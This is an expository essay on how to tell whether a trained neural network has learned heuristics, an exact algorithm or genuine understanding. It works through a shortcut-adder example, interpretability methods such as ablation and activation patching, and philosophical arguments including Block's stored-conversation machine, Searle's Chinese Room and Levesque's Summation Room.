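# Heuristics or understanding: how to tell what a trained neural network has learned about its task

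## What separates a heuristic from an algorithm, and both from understanding

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Networks recognise faces, translate text and write software, and in most cases nobody can state the procedure by which they reach an answer. A network that answers correctly may have learned what makes the answers right, or it may have learned rules of thumb that happen to work on most of the inputs people have tried. The difference can go unnoticed for a long time because it only shows on inputs where the rules of thumb fail. People who ask whether a network "really understands" its task are usually asking, at least in part, which of these it has learned, and the answer depends a good deal on how they define their terms.

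### Training and testing

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network that recognises cats, for example, takes a picture as a list of brightness values and returns a probability that the picture shows a cat. The parameters start out random, and so do the answers. The training program compares each answer with the correct one, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After thousands or millions of these steps, the network's answers on the training examples are close to the correct ones.

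This process doesn't specify how the network gets its answers, so a network that has memorised the examples can have the same loss as one that computes the answers. Engineers therefore hold back some examples as test data and measure the network's accuracy on them. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) gives the usual reasoning that correct predictions on unseen inputs suggest the network has picked up real regularities and has not just memorised examples.

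That inference is reasonable but limited. There are 10 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, and no test covers more than a small fraction of them. The test examples also tend to come from the same source as the training examples, so the same inputs are common or rare in both. The input distribution is how often each input occurs, and accuracy is always measured on some distribution. The task is the full mapping from inputs to correct outputs, including the inputs that nobody tested.

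### Lookup tables, heuristics and algorithms

The crudest way to get answers right is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs and their answers with no rule connecting them. A complete table for adding two three-digit numbers needs a million entries and is always correct. A table for twenty-digit numbers would need 10^40 entries, more than any machine can store, and a partial table gives no answer for inputs it doesn't contain.

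Here, an algorithm is a procedure that has a short description and is correct on every input of the task. A complete table of inputs and outputs is always correct but has no short description, so it doesn't count as an algorithm. A heuristic is a rule, usually with a short description, that gives the right output on most inputs from some distribution but is not guaranteed to be right on all of them.

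Average-case complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how hard problems are on typical inputs, has a precise version of this. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, start from a problem L, where L(x) is the right answer on input x, and a distribution D_n over inputs of size n. A program A is a heuristic algorithm for that problem and that distribution, with error probability at most δ, if for every n

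Pr[A(x) ≠ L(x)] ≤ δ(n), where x is a random input from D_n.

The definition concerns yes-or-no problems, but it applies unchanged to sums. It includes the input distribution, so a program can be called a good heuristic only relative to a particular distribution. Because δ may depend on n, a program can be excellent on short inputs and poor on long ones.

Bogdanov and Trevisan also define an errorless heuristic, which returns either the right answer or a symbol meaning "don't know". The bound δ then limits how often it returns the symbol. If δ = 0.1, either kind of program can fail on up to a tenth of cases, but only the errorless one shows the user which cases to check by other means. Anyone can turn an errorless program into an ordinary heuristic by replacing "don't know" with an arbitrary guess. The reverse is harder because the program must detect the cases it would get wrong, and *Roughly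 Polynomial Time* (2016) notes that this may be difficult. A typical trained network returns an answer for every input with no guarantee attached, so it belongs with the ordinary heuristics unless someone can show that it meets a stronger standard.

Heuristics can still be useful. Nobody knows a fast exact algorithm for the problems that computer scientists call NP-hard, which include many scheduling and packing problems, but heuristics often do very well on them in practice. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012) explain in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* how accurate such heuristics could be. Suppose a fast heuristic for even one NP-hard problem made errors on a number of inputs of each length that grew no faster than some fixed power of the length. Then P would equal NP, and every problem in the large class NP would have a fast exact algorithm. Most researchers think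 this very unlikely, so they would also not expect to find a heuristic that accurate.

Research on language models also uses "heuristic" for something smaller. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) calls a single unit of a network a heuristic if it responds to some pattern in the numbers and pushes the output towards certain answers. A network has a "bag of heuristics" if it adds up many such pushes without a single procedure organising them.

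### A shortcut adder

Addition is a convenient example of the difference because it has an exact algorithm that children learn. They work from right to left. In each column, they add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the total, and carry 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more.

Consider an adder that differs in one detail. It carries into a column only if the two digits in the column to its right sum to 10 or more, ignoring any carry that came into them. On 147 + 256, the units give 7 + 6 = 13, so the adder writes 3 and carries 1 into the tens. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so it correctly writes 0. But 4 + 5 is only 9, so it carries nothing into the hundreds, where 1 + 2 gives 3. The result is 303 instead of 403.

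This toy example resembles behavior found in trained networks. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, call this check the "simple carry" and mention a small network that answered 555 + 446 with 0901, the same answer the shortcut adder gives. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a closely related rule in mid-sized language models.

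To calculate how often the shortcut adder is right, we can treat every digit as random, with 0 to 9 equally likely and leading zeros allowed. We count the final carry out of the leftmost column as part of the answer. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to 10 or more. The adder makes a mistake only when a column sums to 9 and receives a carry. If the sum is 8 or less, an incoming carry cannot bring it to 10, and if the sum is 10 or more, the adder carries anyway.

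Write p(n) for the chance that the adder makes no mistake on n columns. With one column nothing can go wrong, so p(1) = 1, and p(0) = 1 as well. A first mistake at column n needs three things:

- column n sums to 9, which has probability 0.10;
- column n − 1 sends it a carry, and since no mistake has happened yet, that column's own digits must sum to 10 or more, which has probability 0.45;
- the n − 2 columns before those are free of mistakes, which has probability p(n − 2).

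Multiplying these gives the loss from each extra column:

p(n) = p(n − 1) − 0.045 × p(n − 2)

So p(2) = 1 − 0.045 = 0.955, and p(3) = 0.955 − 0.045 = 0.91. Continuing in the same way gives the rest.

| Digits in each number | Sums the shortcut adder gets right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 95.5% |
| 3 | 91.0% |
| 5 | 82.6% |
| 10 | 64.9% |
| 20 | 40.0% |

The adder makes the same mistake every time the conditions for it occur, although its score of 91% looks like that of a system that can add and occasionally slips. A random test can fairly easily miss the fault. The adder gets every sum right on about 39% of random tests with ten three-digit sums, and no test of one-digit sums, however large, would distinguish it from the real algorithm. It scores zero on a test where every question has units digits that carry and tens digits that add up to 9, but somebody has to suspect this particular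 fault before writing that test.

The same rule therefore has δ = 0.09 on random three-digit sums, δ = 0 on sums where no column adds up to 9, and δ = 1 on the targeted set. On random twenty-digit sums it has δ = 0.60, which there is no way to tell from the three-digit score. Something similar happens with real networks. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), when trained networks had to extend to twenty-digit sums, almost all the failures came on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row.

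This adder is easy to make errorless by having it return "don't know" whenever any column other than the units sums to 9. It then declines 19% of three-digit sums (1 − 0.9²), about twice as many as it would have got wrong, because often no carry was coming into that column.

All of these figures follow from a one-line description of the rule. We can use it to work out where the adder fails and how badly it will do on numbers of any length without running any sums, whereas testing could only suggest the answers. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, did something similar with a small network. Their analysis of how it works predicted a rare type of failure, which experiments then confirmed.

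The distinction also matters outside arithmetic because people want to use these systems on inputs that nobody has tested. If a system is known to run the correct algorithm, good performance on short inputs is a reason to trust it on long ones. If it runs on heuristics, a test score supports trust only on inputs similar to those in the test, and it may be hard to say which inputs count as similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Unknown heuristics are enough to produce such a gap, though they are probably not its only cause.

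### What understanding adds

A system can answer correctly on every input and still lack what most people mean by understanding. As a working definition, understanding is a grasp of what makes the answers right, which carries over to new cases and new questions. Philosophers have more exact accounts but disagree about them.

The school algorithm for addition gives the sum of any two numbers written in base ten, but that is all it does. Suppose the numbers are in base eight, where a carry happens at 8 instead of 10. Then 147 + 256 is 425, but a program with the number 10 built into it returns 403 as before. A pupil who understands that a carry trades ten ones for one ten can work out that it now trades eight ones for one eight, and can change the procedure to match. Back in base ten, the same pupil can tell that 303 must be wrong without redoing the sum, because 140 + 250 is already 390.

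That last check, a rough rounding, is itself a heuristic, and using it is evidence of the pupil's understanding. So it would be a mistake to infer that a network lacks understanding merely because it uses some heuristics. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this mistake the "heuristic exclusion fallacy" and argues that heuristics can be part of sound processing as well as alternatives to it. Understanding also seems to come in degrees. On Freeborn's account, a system that only memorises its training data has none, one whose compact internal model supports good predictions under many conditions has a lot, and most real systems lie somewhere between. A single network could plausibly use a table for some inputs, heuristics for others and an algorithm for a third group.

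### Looking inside a network

Anyone can read the shortcut adder's rule, but a network's rule is spread over its unlabeled parameters. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that rule. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. Some networks may have no such algorithm. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proves that, in a precise sense, most programs have no succinct algorithm behind them, and concludes that a network with generic parameters should not be expected to have one either. But training does not pick parameters at random, so what trained networks contain is still an open question that needs experiments.

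A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each incoming number by a parameter, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the output of the layer before. Language models use the transformer design, which splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Components called attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process the information at each position. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes all these components as reading from and writing to a shared stream, which allows researchers to treat them as separate, connected parts. A circuit is a small set of these parts that carries out most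 of the computation for one task.

Researchers find circuits mostly with three tools. A researcher might want to know whether a network that has learned to add three-digit numbers uses the school algorithm or the shortcut.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a quantity from the network's activations, such as whether there is a carry into the hundreds column. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Probing can't settle this because it doesn't involve changing the activations to see whether the output changes.

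In ablation, the researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and checks which parts of the output become wrong. If only the hundreds digit is wrong, the component is probably involved in the carry into the hundreds. Seth and colleagues point out that changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Ablation can also miss components that have backups, because if either of two components is enough for the job, removing just one may change little or nothing.

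Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves a component's activation, and inserts it while the network runs on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If inserting a component's activation from the Louvre run makes the network more likely to answer "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, that component helps process the landmark. It probably doesn't handle English grammar, which is the same in both prompts.

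Patching could show whether the imagined adder runs the school algorithm or the shortcut. Take 147 + 251 = 398, where the units do not carry and the tens sum to 9. Suppose the researcher has found the component that signals a carry out of the units, and inserts its activation from 147 + 256, where the units do carry, into the run on 147 + 251. The tens digit becomes 0 in either case. The hundreds digit rises to 4 if the network runs the school algorithm, giving 408, but stays at 3 if it runs the shortcut, giving 308.

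One such result would not be enough. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, strong evidence for a circuit comes from several interventions that agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. Even then, the choice of inputs matters, as it does for ordinary tests. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the prompts in the experiment. A researcher whose sums never included a column adding up to 9 could find a carry circuit, confirm it by patching and ablation, and still not know whether it was the algorithm or the shortcut.

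## Thought experiments on whether right answers can prove understanding

The shortcut adder can go unnoticed because nobody tests every sum. If someone could test everything, and a system gave a good answer every time, would that prove that it understands? Philosophers have mostly argued about this in terms of the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

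### Block's stored conversations

Passing such a test once proves little because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and returning stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The philosopher Ned Block tells this story in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He then considers a stricter definition that does not depend on a judge, in which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

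Block then describes a machine that meets the definition. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour. Imagine that a large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps as the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores this collection. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Philosophers now often call this machine "Blockhead". Block's argument is:

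1. If the definition is correct, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever a judge types is intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored conversations could do this, for a test of any fixed length.
3. Such a machine is not intelligent.
4. So the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The argument depends mainly on the premise that the machine isn't intelligent. Block supports it by pointing out that if the machine makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant games but no evidence that the man can play.

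Block argues that a machine's intelligence would be its own if programmers built in general methods of learning and solving problems instead of a table. This is his answer to the objection that programmers are behind everything a machine does. He also thinks the table's history is irrelevant. The same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came about by a cosmic accident, because all it does is match strings.

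Block calls what the machine lacks "richness" of information processing and admits that he can't say much more about it. His argument therefore rules out one kind of mechanism but not many others. He would count Martians who behaved like us as intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours.

Like a complete table of sums, Block's table is always right without being an algorithm. No conversation of up to an hour could reveal that it is a table, but anyone who looked inside would see how it works.

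### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) made a broader argument against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He discussed a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People can tell that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's program could draw inferences of this kind.

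Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules match symbols to other symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese, and Searle follows the rules and passes symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. The argument can be set out like this:

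1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program by hand.
3. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Block's argument applies only to a machine that works in a trivial way, but Searle's is meant to apply to every program, including one that learns, reasons and uses exact algorithms throughout. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He thinks that brains understand because of their physical causal powers and that a program alone doesn't supply these.

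According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. He is like a single component of a computer, which nobody expects to understand anything. On this view the first premise is false, because whoever carries out a program need not have the abilities that the program gives to the whole system.

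Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that his head now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He says the only reason to suppose that the Chinese one understands is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute.

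That last complaint is fair, but in his answer Searle infers that if he doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. Inferences of this form often fail. For example, a cell in a person's body can divide without the person dividing. Searle needs a further reason to think understanding is different, and people who don't share his intuition about the room have little reason to accept his conclusion.

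### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes a related argument about systems that learn from text. In its thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

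For small talk this works well. If the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can send back praise of the kind that similar messages have received before. But then a bear chases the islander, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail. Their argument is:

1. The meaning of a message is a relation between its form, such as the letters on the page, and what the speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language.
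2. A system trained only on form never encounters the other side of this relation.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The bear story's prediction about behaviour is a poor guide to systems that learn from far more text than two islanders could write. Current language models give sensible answers to questions like the islander's. This makes the story less persuasive as an illustration, but it doesn't refute the argument about meaning, because that argument's conclusion doesn't depend on how good the answers are.

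Bender and Koller's claim that form alone is not enough to learn meaning is harder to assess. What people write depends on how the world is, so patterns in text contain a lot of information about which things go together. Someone who knew all of these patterns might work out the structure of the world without being able to tell which word goes with which object. Whether they would then know some of the meaning or none of it depends on the theory of meaning. Bender and Koller accept that training on something besides form could provide what is missing. Many current models train on pictures as well as text, so the argument applies to them less directly.

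### The size of the table

Block considers the objection that his machine could never exist. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's test uses 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is refuting a definition, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to do that. This seems right, but people who test real machines want to know what good answers show about machines that can exist, so the size of the table matters a lot to them.

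In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) answers Searle's Chinese Room argument by considering the size of the rule book. He asks what the book would have to contain, and whether anyone could memorise it without learning Chinese. Since nobody knows how to write such a book, he asks the same question about a "Summation Room", in which a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must use a book to return their sums.

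Levesque's Book A is a lookup table for adding twenty numbers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The reader uses the first number to pick a chapter, the second to pick a section, and at the end finds the sum written down. Levesque agrees that someone who does this isn't adding. But the book has (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so every atom would have to hold 10^100 entries. A partial table doesn't help, because even with 10^20 entries, about the most Levesque thought anyone could store, it would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

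Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and a version of the school algorithm. Levesque says that anyone who memorises this book has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. From this he argues:

1. Anything that returns the right sum for every list either looks the sums up or works them out by taking the numbers apart and combining the pieces.
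2. Nothing physical could hold all the sums.
3. A procedure that takes the numbers apart, uses no outside help, and works for lists of any length is addition, however strange it looks.
4. So anything physical that succeeds in the Summation Room is adding.

He then argues that unrestricted conversation in Chinese is much harder to fake than addition, so we should not expect anyone to fake it either.

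The argument ends with an analogy that is looser than the rest, but its discussion of addition is careful. Levesque accepts that a person using a large table can still be adding. He imagines a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a person who uses it repeatedly to work through the list of twenty numbers. He counts this as addition in base ten billion. But someone who used the device once, to add two numbers, would only be looking up the answer. The two cases differ because the repeated procedure extends easily to longer lists.

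In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) calculates how long a conversation could get before Block's machine ran out of space. He estimates, very generously, that the universe could store 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, so there are about 2^(5n) possible conversations of n words. A table with an entry for each would fill the universe after about 140 words, less than a minute of speech.

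A judge can only sample a few of these conversations, so Shieber also has to rule out luck. He calculates that a machine able to handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would have less than about a 1 in 500 chance of doing well on more than 75 of 100 random ones. With 1,000 conversations and the same 75% pass mark, the chance falls to about 1 in 10^27. A good score is therefore strong evidence that the machine can handle at least half of all conversations, and a table covering even half of them would be impossibly large.

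In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber adds that a larger store takes longer to search, because signals need time to cross it. This lowers the limit on conversation length to about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds. These figures are not very sensitive to the assumptions, because each extra second of conversation at normal speaking speed makes the table about 100,000 times larger.

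Shieber agrees with Block that the machine is logically possible, and he allows that other arguments against the Turing Test might succeed. But he defends the test's use as evidence. Block had anticipated a similar move, changing the definition of intelligence to exclude systems whose needs grow exponentially. He objected that this adds a condition on what happens inside the system, so it no longer defines intelligence by behaviour alone. Shieber answers that, given some very weak assumptions about physics, behaviour can show that the condition holds.

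Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that because the table is finite, a computer program that passes the Turing Test certainly exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who says that no machine could pass must therefore claim that the program would need an astronomical amount of time or memory, and nobody knows how to prove that. Aaronson also reports a common reply to Searle, that the Chinese Room seems mindless because people picture something like a giant table, whereas a compact program would need to represent abstract concepts and be able to learn and reason. He finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

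### What a small program can still get away with

These calculations rule out a table, but there are other ways to succeed without a correct algorithm. Levesque's argument is about a person who gets every list right. Testers only see that someone has got every list right so far, and a short set of heuristics could do that quite easily.

One such rule for the Summation Room estimates the carry into a column from only the three columns to its right. It adds them up as 20 three-digit numbers, divides the total by 1,000 and drops the remainder. This leaves out any carry into those three columns from further right. With 20 numbers, that carry is between 0 and 19, and it averages at most 9.5 on random digits. Leaving it out changes the result only if adding it would bring the total to or past the next multiple of 1,000. The last three digits of the total are equally likely to be anything from 000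 to 999, so the chance of an error is at most 9.5 in 1,000, or 0.95%.

The rule ignores nothing in the four rightmost columns, so it can make a mistake in only the other six. It therefore gets at least 100% − 6 × 0.95%, or about 94%, of random lists entirely right. It fits on a page and would comfortably pass Shieber's test for a general capacity, which requires success on half of all inputs, or 80% in the stricter version he suggests. On numbers with a hundred digits, it can go wrong in 96 columns, and the average sum would have almost one wrong digit. By Levesque's standard it isn't addition, because it doesn't work for lists of every length. But nobody could tell this from the size of the program, and a test of ten random lists would probably not reveal it.

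Real inputs make it even easier for a program to succeed with shortcuts. Levesque's 1 in 10^180 assumes that every list is equally likely, but people tend to ask similar questions repeatedly. A modest table for the common questions and some heuristics for the rest could do very well on the inputs users actually send. Block suggested a similar design for conversation, with a relatively small set of stored exchanges plus a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. He noted that such a machine only has to do as well as ordinary people, who misread sentences, get bored and change the subject. He also thought it would need too much memory if the test went on long enough.

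Levesque returned to the problem in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), where he asks whether intelligence might be just a bag of tricks. He rejects that idea, and also the idea that behaviour is the wrong thing to study. He thinks researchers should care less about convincing imitations of intelligent behaviour and more about the behaviour itself and how a system can achieve it.

### Meaning and procedure

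Block and Levesque ask what procedure a system uses to get its answers, while Searle, Bender and Koller ask whether the system's symbols mean anything to it. A system could do well on one question and badly on the other.

Levesque points out that Book B could use unfamiliar symbols in place of the digits, so that the reader never suspects that they stand for numbers. He says that this reader can add. Searle could agree with him about every step the reader takes and still insist that the reader has no idea what the symbols mean, just as he says that an adding machine understands nothing. So the Summation Room is a better answer to someone who thinks the right sums might come from a table than to Searle, whose argument never relied on the rules being simple.

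The same holds for a neural network. If researchers find a circuit for carrying and confirm it with patching and ablation, they have learned that the network follows something like Book B, but not whether its digits refer to numbers. To conclude anything about meaning, they also need a premise about what makes an internal state stand for something.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activity that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The pattern responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in descriptions in different languages. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the model uses the pattern to produce its answers. Beckmann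 and Queloz think it also supports the claim that the pattern represents the bridge, and they draw on theories that identify concepts partly by their role in a system. Someone who agrees with Searle would reject those theories and could accept the experiment without changing their mind.

### Is a language model a Blockhead?

Language models are too small to be tables of conversations. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or about 2^44. At five bits per word, a table of that size could cover every possible exchange only up to about nine words.

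Sceptics who make the comparison usually mean it loosely. As Beckmann and Queloz describe their view, a language model counts which words tend to follow which, and so continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" or "cat", or at most it combines many heuristics based on shallow correlations. Beckmann and Queloz think this is wrong as a general description, because researchers have found compact circuits inside models as well as memorised passages. They prefer to ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task, rather than whether it understands in general.

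Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024) take the Blockhead comparison as a starting hypothesis in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* and look for evidence against it. They find that the abilities of recent models undermine many traditional criticisms of neural networks, but say that moving beyond the comparison depends on studying how the models learn and what happens inside them. Freeborn adds that people often confuse a model's understanding of language with its understanding of the world, which is a separate matter and needs a different kind of evidence.

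In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski and colleagues examine two common ways of arguing that a language model's behaviour is no sign of a mind. One is to show that the behaviour breaks down on inputs a person would handle. The other is to explain the behaviour by a cause that doesn't require a mind. They conclude that both seriously challenge claims that models have minds, but neither is decisive. Block's machine is an extreme case of the second, because its table fully explains its intelligent replies. To argue this way about a language model, a critic has to find the memorised text or heuristics that produce the behaviour, and finding them for one task doesn't show that the model handles other tasks in the same way.

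## What understanding could consist in for a network

The thought experiments leave open what a system would need, besides right answers, to understand something. Philosophers who study knowledge have asked much the same about people, because someone can know many facts about a subject without understanding it. A pupil could memorise 147 + 256 = 403 and a thousand other sums and not know how they are related.

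Many of these philosophers think the pupil lacks a grasp of connections. As Beckmann and Queloz summarise this work, Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm describes it as seeing how the parts of something hang together. Alison Hills and Henk de Regt put more emphasis on what a person who understands can do, such as explain why something is so, draw further conclusions, or work out what would happen if things were different. De Regt also stresses the ability to use a model roughly, without exact calculation. The pupil who rejects 303 because 140 + 250 is already 390 has this ability.

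The grasp and the abilities usually come together in people, but they might not in a machine. It also isn't obvious what "grasping" would mean for a network, so anyone applying these ideas to networks has to replace the word with something a researcher can check.

### Understanding as answering questions well

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding purely by performance. They start with a domain, which consists of a set of questions, a probability distribution over them, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a function S that scores each answer from 0 to 1. They call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". A system understands the domain if and only if, for a random question q from the distribution and the system's answer a(q),

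average of S(q, a(q)) ≥ PG, and Pr[S(q, a(q)) = 0] ≤ RID.

PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7, and RID is a very low limit, such as 0.001. A system that understands can therefore be wrong fairly often, but it is almost never absurd. We judge people in roughly the same way, forgiving an occasional lapse.

A system's average score is fairly easy to estimate from a random sample of questions. If it averages 0.9 on 1,000 questions, testers can be 95% confident that its true average is at least 0.875. Ridiculous answers are harder to rule out because they are rare. If a system gives them with probability r, the chance of seeing none in n questions is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, testers can only conclude that r is probably below 0.003, and they need 10,000 to lower that limit to 0.0003. If people grade the answers at $10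 each, the larger test costs $100,000, and testers have to repeat it whenever the model changes.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that explanations can shorten the test. In their example, half of a domain is multiplication and half is literature. If the system states the procedure it uses to multiply, testers can ask only about literature. Each of those questions then replaces four ordinary ones for estimating the average and about two for ruling out ridiculous answers.

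This works only if the system used the procedure it stated and would use it on every similar question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge these assumptions, which concern the system's mechanism and so fit poorly with the rest of their proposal. They follow the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce in holding that a concept means no more than its practical effects, so they see no point in examining a system's internals. But a tester who doubts the system's explanation must either examine those internals or ask the questions that the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

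They concluded in 2024 that language models did not understand any nontrivial domain, partly because the models gave ridiculous answers too often. This finding applies to the models of the time, and by their own definition only a new test could show whether it holds for later ones.

### Understanding as internal organisation

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding involves grasping connections, and ask what inside a language model could make those connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before.

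Conceptual understanding requires features. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's possible activations that the network has learned to represent some entity or property with. It should respond to the same thing presented in very different ways, reach its highest activations only for that thing, and affect the output. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet met all three conditions. Because features are directions rather than single neurons, a layer can hold many more features than it has neurons, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

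State-of-the-world understanding requires a network to link features in ways that match contingent facts about the world. For example, the parameters of an MLP block can turn activity in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction into activity in an "in San Francisco" direction. These links are fixed after training, but some networks also track a changing situation, such as the position in a board game.

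Principled understanding requires a circuit that computes the correct outputs for a whole class of inputs, so that the network no longer depends on stored cases, but not every general circuit qualifies. For example, language models contain a circuit called an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions Michael Jordan, one attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a second head finds the mark and copies "Jordan". The circuit is general enough to work equally well on random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

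They also distinguish "crystallised" understanding, which a network acquires in training and then only applies, from "fluid" understanding, which is finding a new principle while working on a problem. A network that had learned the school algorithm would have crystallised understanding, while the pupil who adapts that algorithm to base eight shows something closer to the fluid kind.

One model can contain both circuits and cruder mechanisms, so finding a circuit for a task doesn't show that the circuit produced a particular answer. A cruder mechanism may have produced it instead.

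### An internal model that tracks its target

Freeborn offers a more general account, which could apply to people, organisations or machines. A system S understands a property p of a target T to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- S contains a part M that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T;
- M systematically tracks p without memorising it;
- stable "bridge principles" connect the terms of M to those of T;
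- S can use M to derive facts about p, at least approximately.

An adequate model is good enough for the system's purposes, so it may simplify or distort. Bridge principles are conventions, such as the rule that turns a move in a game into an input token or the rule that picks the highest-scoring output. Freeborn requires them to be in place before anyone uses the system and to run automatically. Otherwise a researcher could use a probe to read some quantity out of a network and credit the network with a computation that the probe performed. Freeborn assumes without argument that an internal state can be about something if it plays the right role in prediction and action. A follower of Searle would reject the account because of this assumption.

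The two checks for memorising are robustness and compression. Robustness means that the system's answer should stay the same when the input changes in ways that make no difference to p. Compression means that the system should not have to grow in proportion to the number of examples it gets right.

In one of Freeborn's examples, a network with 4,481 parameters was trained on 262,144 points. For each point, it had to predict a number that is negative inside a doughnut shape, positive outside it and zero on its surface. The surface where the network's predictions were zero was made of flat patches, but it was a single closed surface with exactly one hole. The training data contained no explicit information about holes, and Freeborn concludes that the system understands this property of the doughnut. That seems generous to the network, which only returns one number per point. A separate program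 finds the surface and counts the holes. Freeborn includes this program in the system, but in a note describes the part that finds the surface as the investigator's tool. If that part is only a tool, the system doesn't meet the fourth condition.
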